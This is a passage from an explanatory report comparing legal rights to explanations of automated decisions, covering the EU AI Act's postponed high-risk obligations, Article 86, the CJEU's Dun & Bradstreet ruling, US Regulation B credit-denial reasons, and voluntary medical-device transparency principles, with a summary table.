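None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their starting date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. Systems already on the market before these dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must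 comply by August 2030.

The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the amendments do not change the dates of duties they do not address. They do not address Article 86, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. Its practical effect is uncertain because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. It also does not cover a diagnostic device that is high-risk only because it is a regulated product.

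The amendments also weakened Article 4, which directly concerns readers. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to help staff develop it, and the European Union states that they need not guarantee "any specific level" for any individual.

EU data protection law already provides a separate right. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but explaining how different personal data would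 have changed the result may be. The law thus makes the company responsible for producing an explanation that a lay person can understand. Such a counterfactual could still mislead the loan applicant if it covered only the debt.

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Failing to reach a qualifying score is not a specific enough reason. However, the official interpretation does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice citing insufficient income would therefore be acceptable if income was a principal reason. The applicant might then ask which income the bank had on file, but would not learn from the notice how much more they needed.

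US, Canadian and British regulators published joint principles on transparency for medical devices in 2024. They recommend telling users about a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available. They also recommend designing this information around the people who will use it. The principles are not binding and do not require an explanation of each prediction.

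| Rule | Explanation | Competent reader | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information for interpreting outputs | Not required | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Any tools needed for oversight | The design must make oversight possible | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Not the subject of the competence duty | Required | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Required for the person affected | Not required | Applies, with uncertain effect |
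| EU data protection law | Required for the person affected | Not required | Applies |
| US Regulation B | Principal reasons required | Not required | Applies |
| Medical-device principles | Logic, when available | Information should suit its users | Voluntary |

Even when Article 26 takes effect, its wording will leave unclear whether competence means knowledge of the domain or of the model. A bank might therefore appoint a loan officer who mistakes the 11 points for a fixed penalty, or a data scientist who has never verified anyone's income.
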